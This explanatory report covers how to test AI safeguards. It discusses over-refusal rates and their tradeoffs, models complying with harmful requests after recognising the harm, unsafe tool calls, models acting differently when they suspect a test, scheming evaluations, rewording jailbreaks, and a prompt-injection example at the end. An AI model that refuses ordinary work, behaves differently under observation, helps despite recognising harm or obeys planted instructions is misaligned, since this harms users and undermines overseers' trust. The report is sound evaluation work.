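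The second ranking may not be the right one, because the calibration score treats both kinds of error as equally serious. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, o4-mini would fail to refuse 4 harmful ones and needlessly refuse 49 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 Mini would fail to refuse about 10 and needlessly refuse about 7. Choosing o4-mini would therefore prevent about 6 failures but add about 42 needless refusals, so it is the better choice only if one failure is more than seven times as serious as one needless refusal. In ordinary use, where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, a failure would have to be even more serious than that. Publishing both rates lets readers decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

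The paper compares five reasoning models with related models that answer directly:

| Reasoning model | Direct-answer model | Calibration with reasoning | Calibration without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 (+0.10 to +0.25) |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to +0.08) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
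| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

Most of these pairs differ in more than their reasoning, so comparing them shows little about what happens when a user changes a setting. The Qwen3 pair is the closest to that situation. The paper describes it as one base model with thinking switched on or off, although two models with the same base can still differ in later training. With thinking off, Qwen3's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher on harmful prompts and 15.3 points higher on harmless ones. With thinking on, most of the errors came after the model had explicitly weighed whether to comply.

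Interpreting the long-context results also requires tests with harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b harmless tasks with the same structure as the harmful ones, and it correctly identified the intended task in 95% to 100% of cases. Broad over-refusal is therefore unlikely to explain its safe responses in the main comparison. But the comparison used the default reasoning setting, so it doesn't show whether high effort makes the model refuse harmless requests more often.

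Training meant to make reasoning safer often also increases over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tested six such methods. One of them, ThinkSafe, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance on their difficult prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. A provider that reported only the drop in harmful compliance would be describing a real improvement but omitting its main drawback.

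### Claude in the 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests, so the results mainly reflect the models' own behaviour. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but with different reasoning settings.

OpenAI (2025) ran Claude with reasoning on in most tests and labelled the additional results obtained with reasoning off. It found that reasoning models tended to perform best across the exercise, but the Claude models did better with reasoning off in one jailbreak scenario. Opus 4 also did better without reasoning in tests of scheming, which examine whether a model deceives people or secretly pursues its own aims.

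The contrast can arise because comparing models and comparing settings measure different things. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, may resist jailbreaks better than GPT-4o because of its training, its reasoning or both. Turning reasoning off in Claude gives more direct evidence about the effect of reasoning, but only for two older models in particular scenarios. OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise.

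Anthropic's main test used the opposite setting. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes thousands of simulated conversations between an automated auditor and the models, in which Claude ran without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode. The researchers found o3 comparable to or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of their evaluations. Where that finding rests on the auditor's conversations, it compares o3, a reasoning model, with Claude models that ran without reasoning.

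A reader who combined the two reports without checking the settings could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If Claude did worse in one company's test than in the other's, the reason could be the reasoning setting, the prompts, the scoring or the length of the conversations. Neither report shows how Anthropic's results would have changed with extended thinking on.

The same check applies to system cards. If a card gives one refusal rate for a model with several reasoning settings, the reader should find out which setting produced it.

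### Choosing which settings to test

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the direction of their results varies by model. A tester therefore can't assume that the highest setting is the safest or that reasoning makes no difference.

The tester should start with the default setting because most users will never change it. The tester should then test every other setting that users can choose through the access route being tested.

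Automatic selection needs its own test, even if the tester already has results for every fixed setting. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful prompts are blunt, and the model refuses them at every effort level. The other 20 are harder to recognise, and the model refuses 10% of them at low effort and 80% at high effort. Its overall refusal rate is 82% at low effort and 96% at high effort.

If the system gives high effort to half of the prompts at random, the expected rate is 89%. The rate rises to 96% if that half includes all 20 difficult prompts and falls to 82% if it includes none of them. The amount of reasoning is similar in all three cases, so an average of the fixed settings can't predict the result.

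The tester should set reasoning with the provider's control, because an instruction in the prompt may not work. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, five of seven reasoning models kept reasoning when the researchers tried to suppress it. Where the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, saving it with each response shows whether the setting took effect and how much reasoning an automatic system used.

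Testers should keep everything else in the configuration the same, including the limit on output length if it leaves enough room for the longest reasoning. At high effort, a model may reach the limit before it starts its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded a small number of reasoning chains that did not finish in time. Counting such cases as refusals would make high effort look safer than it is, so testers should report them in a separate column.

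If users can see the reasoning, the judge should check it for harmful content separately from the final answer, because a refusal at the end doesn't remove what the model has already shown.

Testing every setting can be expensive. A test with 400 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, each run twice under five settings, needs 6,000 runs, and high-effort runs can be many times longer than low-effort ones. If that is too much, using a smaller random sample under every setting is better than leaving a setting out. A sample of 100 harmful prompts would usually reveal a difference as large as the one between 72% and 91% for gpt-oss-120b, but would often miss a difference of a few percentage points.

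### Reporting the settings separately

This table shows invented results for a test of that size, with 800 runs on harmful prompts and 400 on harmless ones under each setting.

| Setting | Harmful prompts: refused | Harmful prompts: harmful answer | Harmful prompts: no answer before the limit | Harmless prompts: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 86% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Low | 88% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
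| Medium (default) | 94% | 2% | 0.5% | 6% |
| High | 95% | 1.5% | 3% | 11% |
| Automatic | 90% | 4% | 0.5% | 4% |

The average harmful-compliance rate across the five settings is 3.7%. That is almost twice the rate at the default setting and well below the rate with reasoning off, so it misleads readers about both. An average makes sense only if the tester knows how often people use each setting and weights the results accordingly.

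High effort looks slightly safer than medium, with 12 harmful answers compared with 16, but that difference could easily be chance. The rise in needless refusals, from 24 to 44, is better supported. The paired method for comparing two model versions also works for comparing two settings. Comparing each setting only with the default, rather than comparing every pair, reduces false alarms.

Which row matters most depends on the claim. The default setting best shows what typical users will experience. Someone seeking harmful help can choose whichever setting works best, so a claim about deliberate misuse should use the weakest setting, which here has a rate of 6%. That setting may look weakest of the five partly by chance, so the tester should run it again on new prompts before publishing the figure.

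## Varying the surrounding context and choosing which combinations to test

A model may have only a few reasoning settings, but it can receive the same request in any number of contexts. The user can reword it or give a reason for it, the operator can add a system prompt or tools, and the request can come at the start of a conversation or after 50 earlier messages. Testers can try only a sample of these contexts, so it helps to know which kinds are most likely to change a refusal, and which combinations of context, version and setting to test.

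### Wording

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) studied how small rewordings affect two older OpenAI models. Heverin started with prompts the models had refused, including requests for malicious code and ransomware notes, then made 25 variants of each and labelled the responses by hand.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, all refused | 65 | 66 |
| Responses to reworded prompts | 1,625 | 1,649 |
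| Refusal | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Original prompts with at least one non-refusal | 27.7% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both refused over 94% of the time, yet nearly a third of the prompts had at least one variant that was not refused. If every variant had been equally likely to get through, that share would have been about 67% for GPT-4o and 74% for GPT-4.1, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. The content of the request mattered more than Heverin's rewording. GPT-4o failed to refuse requests for ransomware text in 16% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 24%, while both models refused every request for malware code.

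The study probably overstates the effect of wording. Some variants asked for less than the original, such as a high-level description, so a partial answer may have been appropriate. The 3,274 runs also include no repeats of the original wording. Even with identical wording, a prompt that fails in 2% of runs has a 40% chance of failing at least once in 25 runs. To measure the effect of wording, a tester should run the original prompt as many times as the variants.

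Refusals of harmless requests can be just as sensitive to wording. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 requests meant to be harmless. Models accepted some phrasings and refused close paraphrases of them. An automatic check passed a paraphrase if it scored at least 0.60 for similarity, where 1 means the same. That threshold may let some changes of meaning through, so people should check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing.

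### Stated purpose

A model may treat the same request differently depending on why the user wants it. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether four models will generate rhetorical fallacies for 80 claims under seven framings, some of which give a purpose. Average refusal rates varied little with the choice of claim, from 19.3% to 30.3%, but the framing had a large effect. Compared with a direct request, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 48 percentage points more often under the political framing and about 28 points more often under the manipulative framing.

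With a coaching purpose, all four models almost never refused, but 89.2% to 99.1% of the compliant answers labelled the fallacy as a fallacy.

Stating a respectable purpose can also make a model more cautious. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an informal forum post from 2025, describes a small test of four models. The models were given a harmless task, rewriting harmful queries as safe paraphrases, with the same 100 items in each of three runs. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, completed the task.

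This is weak evidence about how large such effects are, because the test covered one phrase and one task on models that are now old, and nobody appears to have reviewed it formally. But it is a good reason not to assume that a stated purpose can only make models more willing to help. Testers who mention their research in a prompt should also run the prompt without mentioning it.

### System prompts

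An operator who adds "refuse unsafe requests" to a system prompt will probably see more refusals. The model may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it may be refusing more requests of all kinds. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish these two effects.

Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Then:

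discriminability: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

refusal criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests more accurately. A lower *c* means the model refuses both kinds of request more readily.

The study crossed eight types of system prompt with three levels of clarity and tested 13 models on the same benchmark requests. The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. Discriminability varied much less, and the direction of its differences depended on the model. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

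For example, suppose *d*′ stays at 2.4, which is within the range the study found. Moving *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 then raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

The evidence is much stronger for open models than for the latest commercial ones, because the open models responded to 850 requests under each prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30. The method also counts safe, limited help as a non-refusal, so a prompt that led a model to redirect harmful requests instead of refusing them would appear to reduce the model's discriminability, even if no answer became more dangerous.

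A tester who knows the operator's system prompt should use it word for word. Repeating the test without the prompt shows how much of the refusal rate depends on it.

### Earlier turns and language

A model may be more likely to help if it has already helped with related work earlier in the conversation, and less likely if it has recently refused. The long-context results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that even unrelated text can weaken a safeguard.

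A tester can check how an earlier conversation affects a safeguard by sending the same final request in three ways: alone, after an unrelated conversation, and after a related conversation of the same length. If the safeguard appears less often after both conversations, and by the same amount, length is the more likely cause. If it appears less often only after the related one, the subject probably matters.

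The tester can script the earlier turns, including the model's replies, so that every version receives identical text. But the model might never have written those replies itself. A live conversation with a person or a simulated user is more realistic, but it develops differently each time, which makes two versions harder to compare. It makes sense to compare versions with scripted turns and use live conversations to check whether the result also appears in realistic use. Testers need to measure separately whether a model recognises an intent that builds up over several turns.

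A change of language can affect both the model and the test. Developers may have less safety training data in some languages, and the model may understand the request less well. An English-only test, such as the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, cannot show whether a safeguard works in other languages. A fair comparison uses translations of every harmful and harmless prompt, checked by fluent speakers, and keeps the language of the system prompt fixed.

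The judge also needs checking in each language. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful in both English and Swahili, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Swahili. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 9% and 6%, and the model would look safer in Swahili only because the judge missed more of the harmful answers there.

### Tools that let the model act

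A model with tools can do harm without writing anything harmful, for example by changing a pupil's grade or sending money. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with tools. They gave each of five open models 384 harmful requests in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus more pressure in the prompt. Automatic rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions.

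When given tools and no added pressure, models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The researchers also varied the system prompt, and the last three columns of the table show this share under each prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
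| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Command R looks the safest partly because it is less likely to use tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests, it used tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. Tests of agents therefore need harmless tasks, just as tests of chat models need harmless prompts.

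Tools may not explain the whole effect, because the prompt wording also changed. Prompts in the tool conditions named specific tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention any. An extra condition that kept the chat wording and only made the tools available would have separated the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal occurred when a tool was available but the model had not been told to use it. The models still held substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but applied a different threshold for refusing. Testers should therefore record which tools were available, even when the model used none.

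### Signs that the prompt is a test

A model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model refuses more when a prompt looks like a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in ordinary use. It could also refuse less, which would make the measured rate too low.

*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) compared how often six models from different developers refused prompts that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had labelled as tests or ordinary use. The models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often than the ordinary-use prompts. For five of the six, the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

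This is a correlation with prompt type. The two groups contain different requests, and the test prompts may include more harmful ones or differ in format. Jonnalagadda acknowledges in a single-author draft that the comparison can't distinguish these explanations from the model recognizing a test.

Testing the same prompts with and without a notice gives better evidence about cause. Jonnalagadda did this with 297 prompts, using a system prompt to tell the models they were in an evaluation that safety researchers would review. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, and Qwen3-235B's rose by 5.4. The other four models showed no detectable change.

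*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (2026), a summary of the same work, opens with much larger effects for these two models, 34 points less and 22 points more. Those figures come from only 65 and 92 prompts, drawn from a different, safety-focused collection and selected because the notice had not changed whether the model mentioned being tested. The smaller figures don't depend on that selection, but they cover a broader mix of prompts.

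Even when a notice changes the refusal rate, the idea of a test may not be what caused it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 35 open models with different statements attached:

| Statement added to the prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

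Both statements made the models more cautious, by similar amounts. A researcher who compared only the first two rows might conclude that the models behaved better for a grader, even though a claim that the situation was real had a similar effect. The choice of judge also mattered here, since a keyword search put all three rates between 17% and 18% and missed almost the entire effect.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. In a pilot study of five chat models, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that only one family, OLMo-3, refused more when the prompt described a test than when it described real use. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that a notice about testing reduced bias in almost all the models for which it shows results, but it measured how models' own values shape their answers, not whether they refuse.

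It is harder to establish whether recognising a test causes a model to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B. The model refused in 34.7% of runs whose reasoning didn't mention a test, and in 79.8% of those whose reasoning described a test of its safety. But some prompts may make the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse, and a model already leaning towards refusal may mention a test as it reasons. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. This changed compliance, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether recognising a test causes refusal.

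Other attempts to show a causal link have given mixed results. Jonnalagadda at first found that Qwen3's refusals rose by about 22 points more on prompts where the notice led it to mention a test. On new prompts, the estimate was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. Jonnalagadda also cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed such mentions in eight open reasoning models and found little effect. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples in which changing a model's internal signal of being tested switched its answer between refusal and compliance. These examples show that the signal can affect a decision, but they don't establish how often it does.

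Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured an internal signal that separates tests from real conversations in six open models, and compared it with what the models wrote. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal may partly reflect the prompt's format. When Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, some models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance.

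Testers can write each request both as a typical benchmark question and as a message from an ordinary user, keeping the harmful content the same, and compare the refusal rates. A gap between the two rates shows that the benchmark result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use, whatever the cause. The task should make sense, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked.

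### When one factor changes the effect of another

Factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of another. Under the neutral system prompt, Gemma and Mistral each made unsafe tool calls for 25% of the requests they refused in chat. A safety reminder lowered the rate to 3% for Gemma but only to 23% for Mistral. A tester who assumed Mistral's rate would fall to the same level as Gemma's would have underestimated it by 20 percentage points.

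The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (25 − 3) − (25 − 23) = 20 percentage points

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single effect, because the estimate combines the sampling error of four rates instead of two. To get the same margin of error, a tester needs about twice as many independent runs in each of the four groups. If the chat refusals were spread evenly over the three system prompts, each Gemma rate is based on about 81 requests and each Mistral rate on about 56. The 95% margin on the 20-point interaction is then about ±19 points, so its size is very uncertain.

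### Choosing among 48 combinations

Suppose a tester wants to compare two model versions, three reasoning settings, four contexts and two access routes. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations, or cells. With 200 prompts and five runs of each, every cell needs 1,000 responses and the whole test needs 48,000.

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials in each of 48 combinations. If the model refuses 99% of the time in 47 of them and 60% of the time in the other, its average refusal rate is still 98.2%. The average doesn't show that the weak combination produces 400 of the 870 non-refusals, or 46%.

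A full design tests all 48 cells, so it can reveal any interaction among the chosen factors. It can use just a few prompts per cell. Gupta, Saha and colleagues crossed six factors into 576 cells and wrote only four prompts for each. Four prompts are far too few to judge a single cell, but pooling the cells that share a setting gives a reasonable estimate of that setting's average effect.

The smallest partial design starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time. In this example, it needs eight cells: the baseline, one other version, two other reasoning settings, three other contexts and one other access route. It shows the effect of each change on its own, but it never tests two changes together. If the safeguard fails only when tools are available and reasoning is off, and the baseline has reasoning on and no tools, this design will miss the failure however many runs it uses.

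A pairwise design covers every combination of two settings at least once. Twelve cells are enough here:

| Context | Reasoning off | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | Old version, developer's API | New version, cloud host | Old version, developer's API |
| Operator's system prompt | New version, developer's API | Old version, cloud host | New version, developer's API |
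| Earlier conversation | Old version, cloud host | New version, developer's API | Old version, cloud host |
| Tools available | New version, cloud host | Old version, developer's API | New version, cloud host |

This design would detect a failure that always occurs when tools are available and reasoning is off, because the bottom-left cell has both conditions. It would miss the failure if the old version were also required. If only one of the 48 cells is weak, the chance that it is among the 12 tested is one in four.

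Testing only some combinations can also leave the cause of a difference unclear. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two configurations of an open model. One ran on the developer's service with reasoning on and a filter active, and the other ran on a third-party host with reasoning off and no filter at the host. A difference between their results could therefore come from the hosting service, the reasoning setting or the filter.

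A risk-based design focuses on the combinations where a failure would matter most or seems most likely. These might include the default configuration, the setting with the weakest earlier results, and any context in which the model can take actions. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it depends on the tester's expectations, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives good reason to distrust.

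Screening every cell with a small sample first is often better. Suppose the tester sends 20 randomly chosen prompts to each of the 48 cells, once each, and flags any cell with three or more non-refusals. This takes 960 responses. A cell that refuses 60% of the time has a 99.6% chance of being flagged. If the other 47 cells refuse 99% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is only about 5%. However, the method is poor at detecting smaller weaknesses, since a cell with a 95% refusal rate has only about an 8% chance of being flagged.

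The tester can then collect 1,000 responses from each flagged cell, the default configuration and each cell with the most serious consequences, using new prompts so that the screening results don't bias the estimates. With six such cells, the total is 6,960 responses, about a seventh of the full design.

| Design | Cells | Responses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 48 | 48,000 | Failures in contexts or settings outside the 48 cells |
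| One change at a time | 8 | 8,000 | Failures that need two or more changes from the baseline |
| Pairwise | 12 | 12,000 | Failures that need three or more particular settings |
| Risk-based, with six cells | 6 | 6,000 | Failures in cells that nobody thought risky |
| Screening, then six full cells | 48, then 6 | 6,960 | Modest declines in cells without a full test |

After finding a weak cell, the tester can identify what causes the failure by testing cells that differ from it in only one setting. In this example, each cell has seven such neighbours. If the refusal rate returns to 99% without tools but stays at 60% on the other access route, the failure depends on the tools, not the route.

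## Testing whether the model or its filters detect misuse

A refusal rate measures how often a system declined harmful requests, but not whether the model or a filter detected the harm. A model can detect the harm and help anyway, or refuse for an unrelated reason. Developers would fix these problems in different ways, so testers should label each response separately for detection and refusal.

### Scoring detection and refusal separately

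The table shows the four possible outcomes when a pupil asks a homework helper to forge a sick note from a parent.

| | Refused | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognised | The model says that the note would be a forgery and declines | The model says that the note would be a forgery, then writes it |
| Harm not recognised | The model declines because the operator allows only schoolwork | The model assumes that a parent is asking and writes the note |

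The detection rate is the share of responses in the top row, and the refusal rate is the share in the left column. The two rates can differ widely, as in these invented results for 100 harmful requests:

| | Recognised, refused | Recognised, helped | Unrecognised, refused | Unrecognised, helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 30 | 18 |

Both models refuse 80 requests, but Model A recognises 90 as harmful and Model B only 52. Most of Model A's failures come after it has recognised the harm, so its developer should work on how it responds to requests it recognises as harmful. Model B mainly needs to get better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate is also less likely to hold in another configuration, because it refuses 30 requests without recognising them as harmful. If those refusals come from an operator's instruction to discuss only schoolwork,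 removing that instruction could lower the rate to 50%.

Detection tests need harmless requests too, since a model that calls every request suspicious would have a perfect detection rate.

### What counts as evidence of recognition

The clearest evidence of detection is usually an answer that names the specific harm. A general warning is weaker evidence, because some models attach one to every answer on a sensitive subject. Testers can check for this by counting how often the same warning appears in answers to harmless requests.

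If a filter stopped the request, the provider's refusal category may show what the filter detected, but not whether the model would also have recognised the harm.

A model's visible reasoning can show that it recognised harm even when its final answer doesn't mention it, as in Yong and Bach's study of self-jailbreaking. But a model can also recognise something without writing about it, as Heidari and colleagues' results on evaluation awareness suggest, and some services show users only a summary of the reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't mention harm, the right label is therefore "no sign of recognition" rather than the stronger "not recognised".

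For closed models, a tester can compare two versions of a request that differ only in a sign of harmful intent. Suppose a pupil asks for help writing a sick note, and in one version adds that the parent must not find out. If the system refuses in 18 of 20 runs with that sentence and 2 of 20 without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the difference. The comparison is good evidence that the system detected the sign of misuse across the 20 runs, but it can't show whether the model or a filter detected it, or what happened in any single run.

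Asking the model afterwards whether a request was harmful is a poor test of whether it recognised the harm while answering. A correct answer shows only that the model can recognise the harm when asked.

### The refusal cliff

With open models, researchers can also look for recognition in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, did this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

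*P*(refusal | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on activations at the last token before the answer, using harmful prompts the model had refused and harmless prompts it had answered. The probe was right on more than 95% of examples held back from training. They then applied it to every token of the model's reasoning on harmful prompts.

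In models that did poorly on safety benchmarks, the refusal score rose as the model reasoned, levelled off, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, these models scored about as high as better-aligned ones. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the drop. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or none, and in such models the score could rise towards the end.

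The refusal score drops at the fixed markers that close the reasoning. The researchers examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and found that a small number of them pushed the score down. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models, which is much better evidence of a causal role than the scores alone. But they measured this effect on harmful prompts, so it could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse everything.

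They also trained the two distilled models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drop in refusal score. On one benchmark, the rate of harmful answers fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. Such a large improvement from so few examples fits the idea that the models could already recognise harm. The main comparison had no group of 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show that choosing examples by the size of the drop was essential.

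The probe may detect harmful prompts rather than an intention to refuse, because all the refused prompts in its training data were harmful and all the answered ones harmless. A high score during reasoning would then mean that the model had detected the harm, whether or not it was going to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of reasoning often determined the outcome in a small distilled model. That fits this interpretation, because a model already heading towards compliance could still score highly.

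Training the probe only at the last token raises another doubt, because activations there may differ systematically from those in the middle of the reasoning. Testing the probe on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses would help show what the probe measures.

Whichever interpretation is right, the study is evidence that some open models recognise misuse and help anyway. It doesn't show how common this failure is in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, whose internal activations outside testers cannot access.

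### Ten chatbots and users planning violence

A test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, shows why refusing a request and discouraging the user also need separate scores. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as teenagers who seemed to be planning violent attacks and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. According to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*, they set half the scenarios in the United States and half in Ireland.

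Punto Informatico's *I chatbot AI forniscono consigli su sparatorie e omicidi* describes conversations of four questions each. The first two suggested mental distress and an interest in violent crime, and the last two asked about a target's location and about weapons. The researchers analysed 720 responses, or 72 per product. Voronoi's *Research* lists their three labels: "assisted" for usable information that could support the violence, "refused", and "not actionable" for answers without useful or harmful details.

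Overall, the chatbots helped in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Both averages hide large differences between products. Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the report's key findings, gives these rates:

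| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68%, discouraged violence in 76% |

Claude gave most of the responses that discouraged violence. If it did so in 76% of its 72 responses, it gave about 55 of the roughly 86 such responses in the whole test. The other nine products together discouraged violence in only about 5% of their responses.

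My AI refused more often than it helped, yet beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reposts CCDH's summary, names Claude as the only product that actively tried to dissuade users. My AI's refusals may have prevented harm, but they are weaker evidence than dissuasion that it recognised what the user was planning, because a bare refusal could be a reaction to the word "rifle".

Some responses combined discouragement with help. Voronoi gives Claude's assistance rate as 31%, so at most 69% of Claude's responses gave no help. If the 76% discouragement rate covers the same responses, at least 7% of them, or about five, must have both discouraged violence and assisted with it. Copilot told one user that it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice on rifles. That answer probably belongs under "recognised and helped", although the remark could be a stock response to questions about weapons.

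Slides from CCDH, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), describe Claude as refusing after it detected violent intent. The high rate of discouragement makes this plausible. A tester could check it by sending only the last two questions in a new chat. If Claude refused just as often, the subject of weapons would explain the refusals better than the signs of intent. If it usually answered, the earlier messages must have mattered.

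The differences between Claude and the least safe products are too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of Claude and My AI is less certain. If all 72 responses were independent, the 95% margin on Claude's refusal rate would be about ±11 percentage points. But responses within a scenario are probably similar. With four responses per scenario and a correlation of 0.6 between them, the margin would be about ±18 points, wider than the 14-point gap between Claude and My AI. Gizmodo also considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

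The accounts also differed in stated age. Engadget describes the users as 13-year-old boys, but Punto Informatico reports that the accounts on Claude, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika listed an age of 18. Providers may apply stricter safeguards to younger users, so the stated ages could explain part of the difference between products.

The results are also out of date for current products. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. These statements are good reasons to test again, but they don't show how much the products improved. Products can also get worse. NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reports that the researchers were unsure how Claude would perform if they repeated the test, because Anthropic had since dropped a long-standing safety pledge.

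Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers a later study of ChatGPT with simulated child users, apparently also by CCDH, although the article gets the organisation's name slightly wrong. The study focused on self-harm and emotional dependence, so its 41% rate of harmful responses can't be compared with ChatGPT's results on planning violence.

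### Malicious instructions in documents and web pages

Harmful intent can come from someone other than the user. An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may find instructions planted there to divert it from its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to summarise a museum's web page, and text on the page tells the agent to send the pupils' email addresses to a stranger. The teacher's request is harmless, so instead of refusing it, the agent should ignore the planted instruction, warn the teacher and finish the summary.

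Here, detection means recognising the instruction as malicious, and not following it is the equivalent of refusal. The next table gives invented results for one model version on 200 pages with planted instructions.

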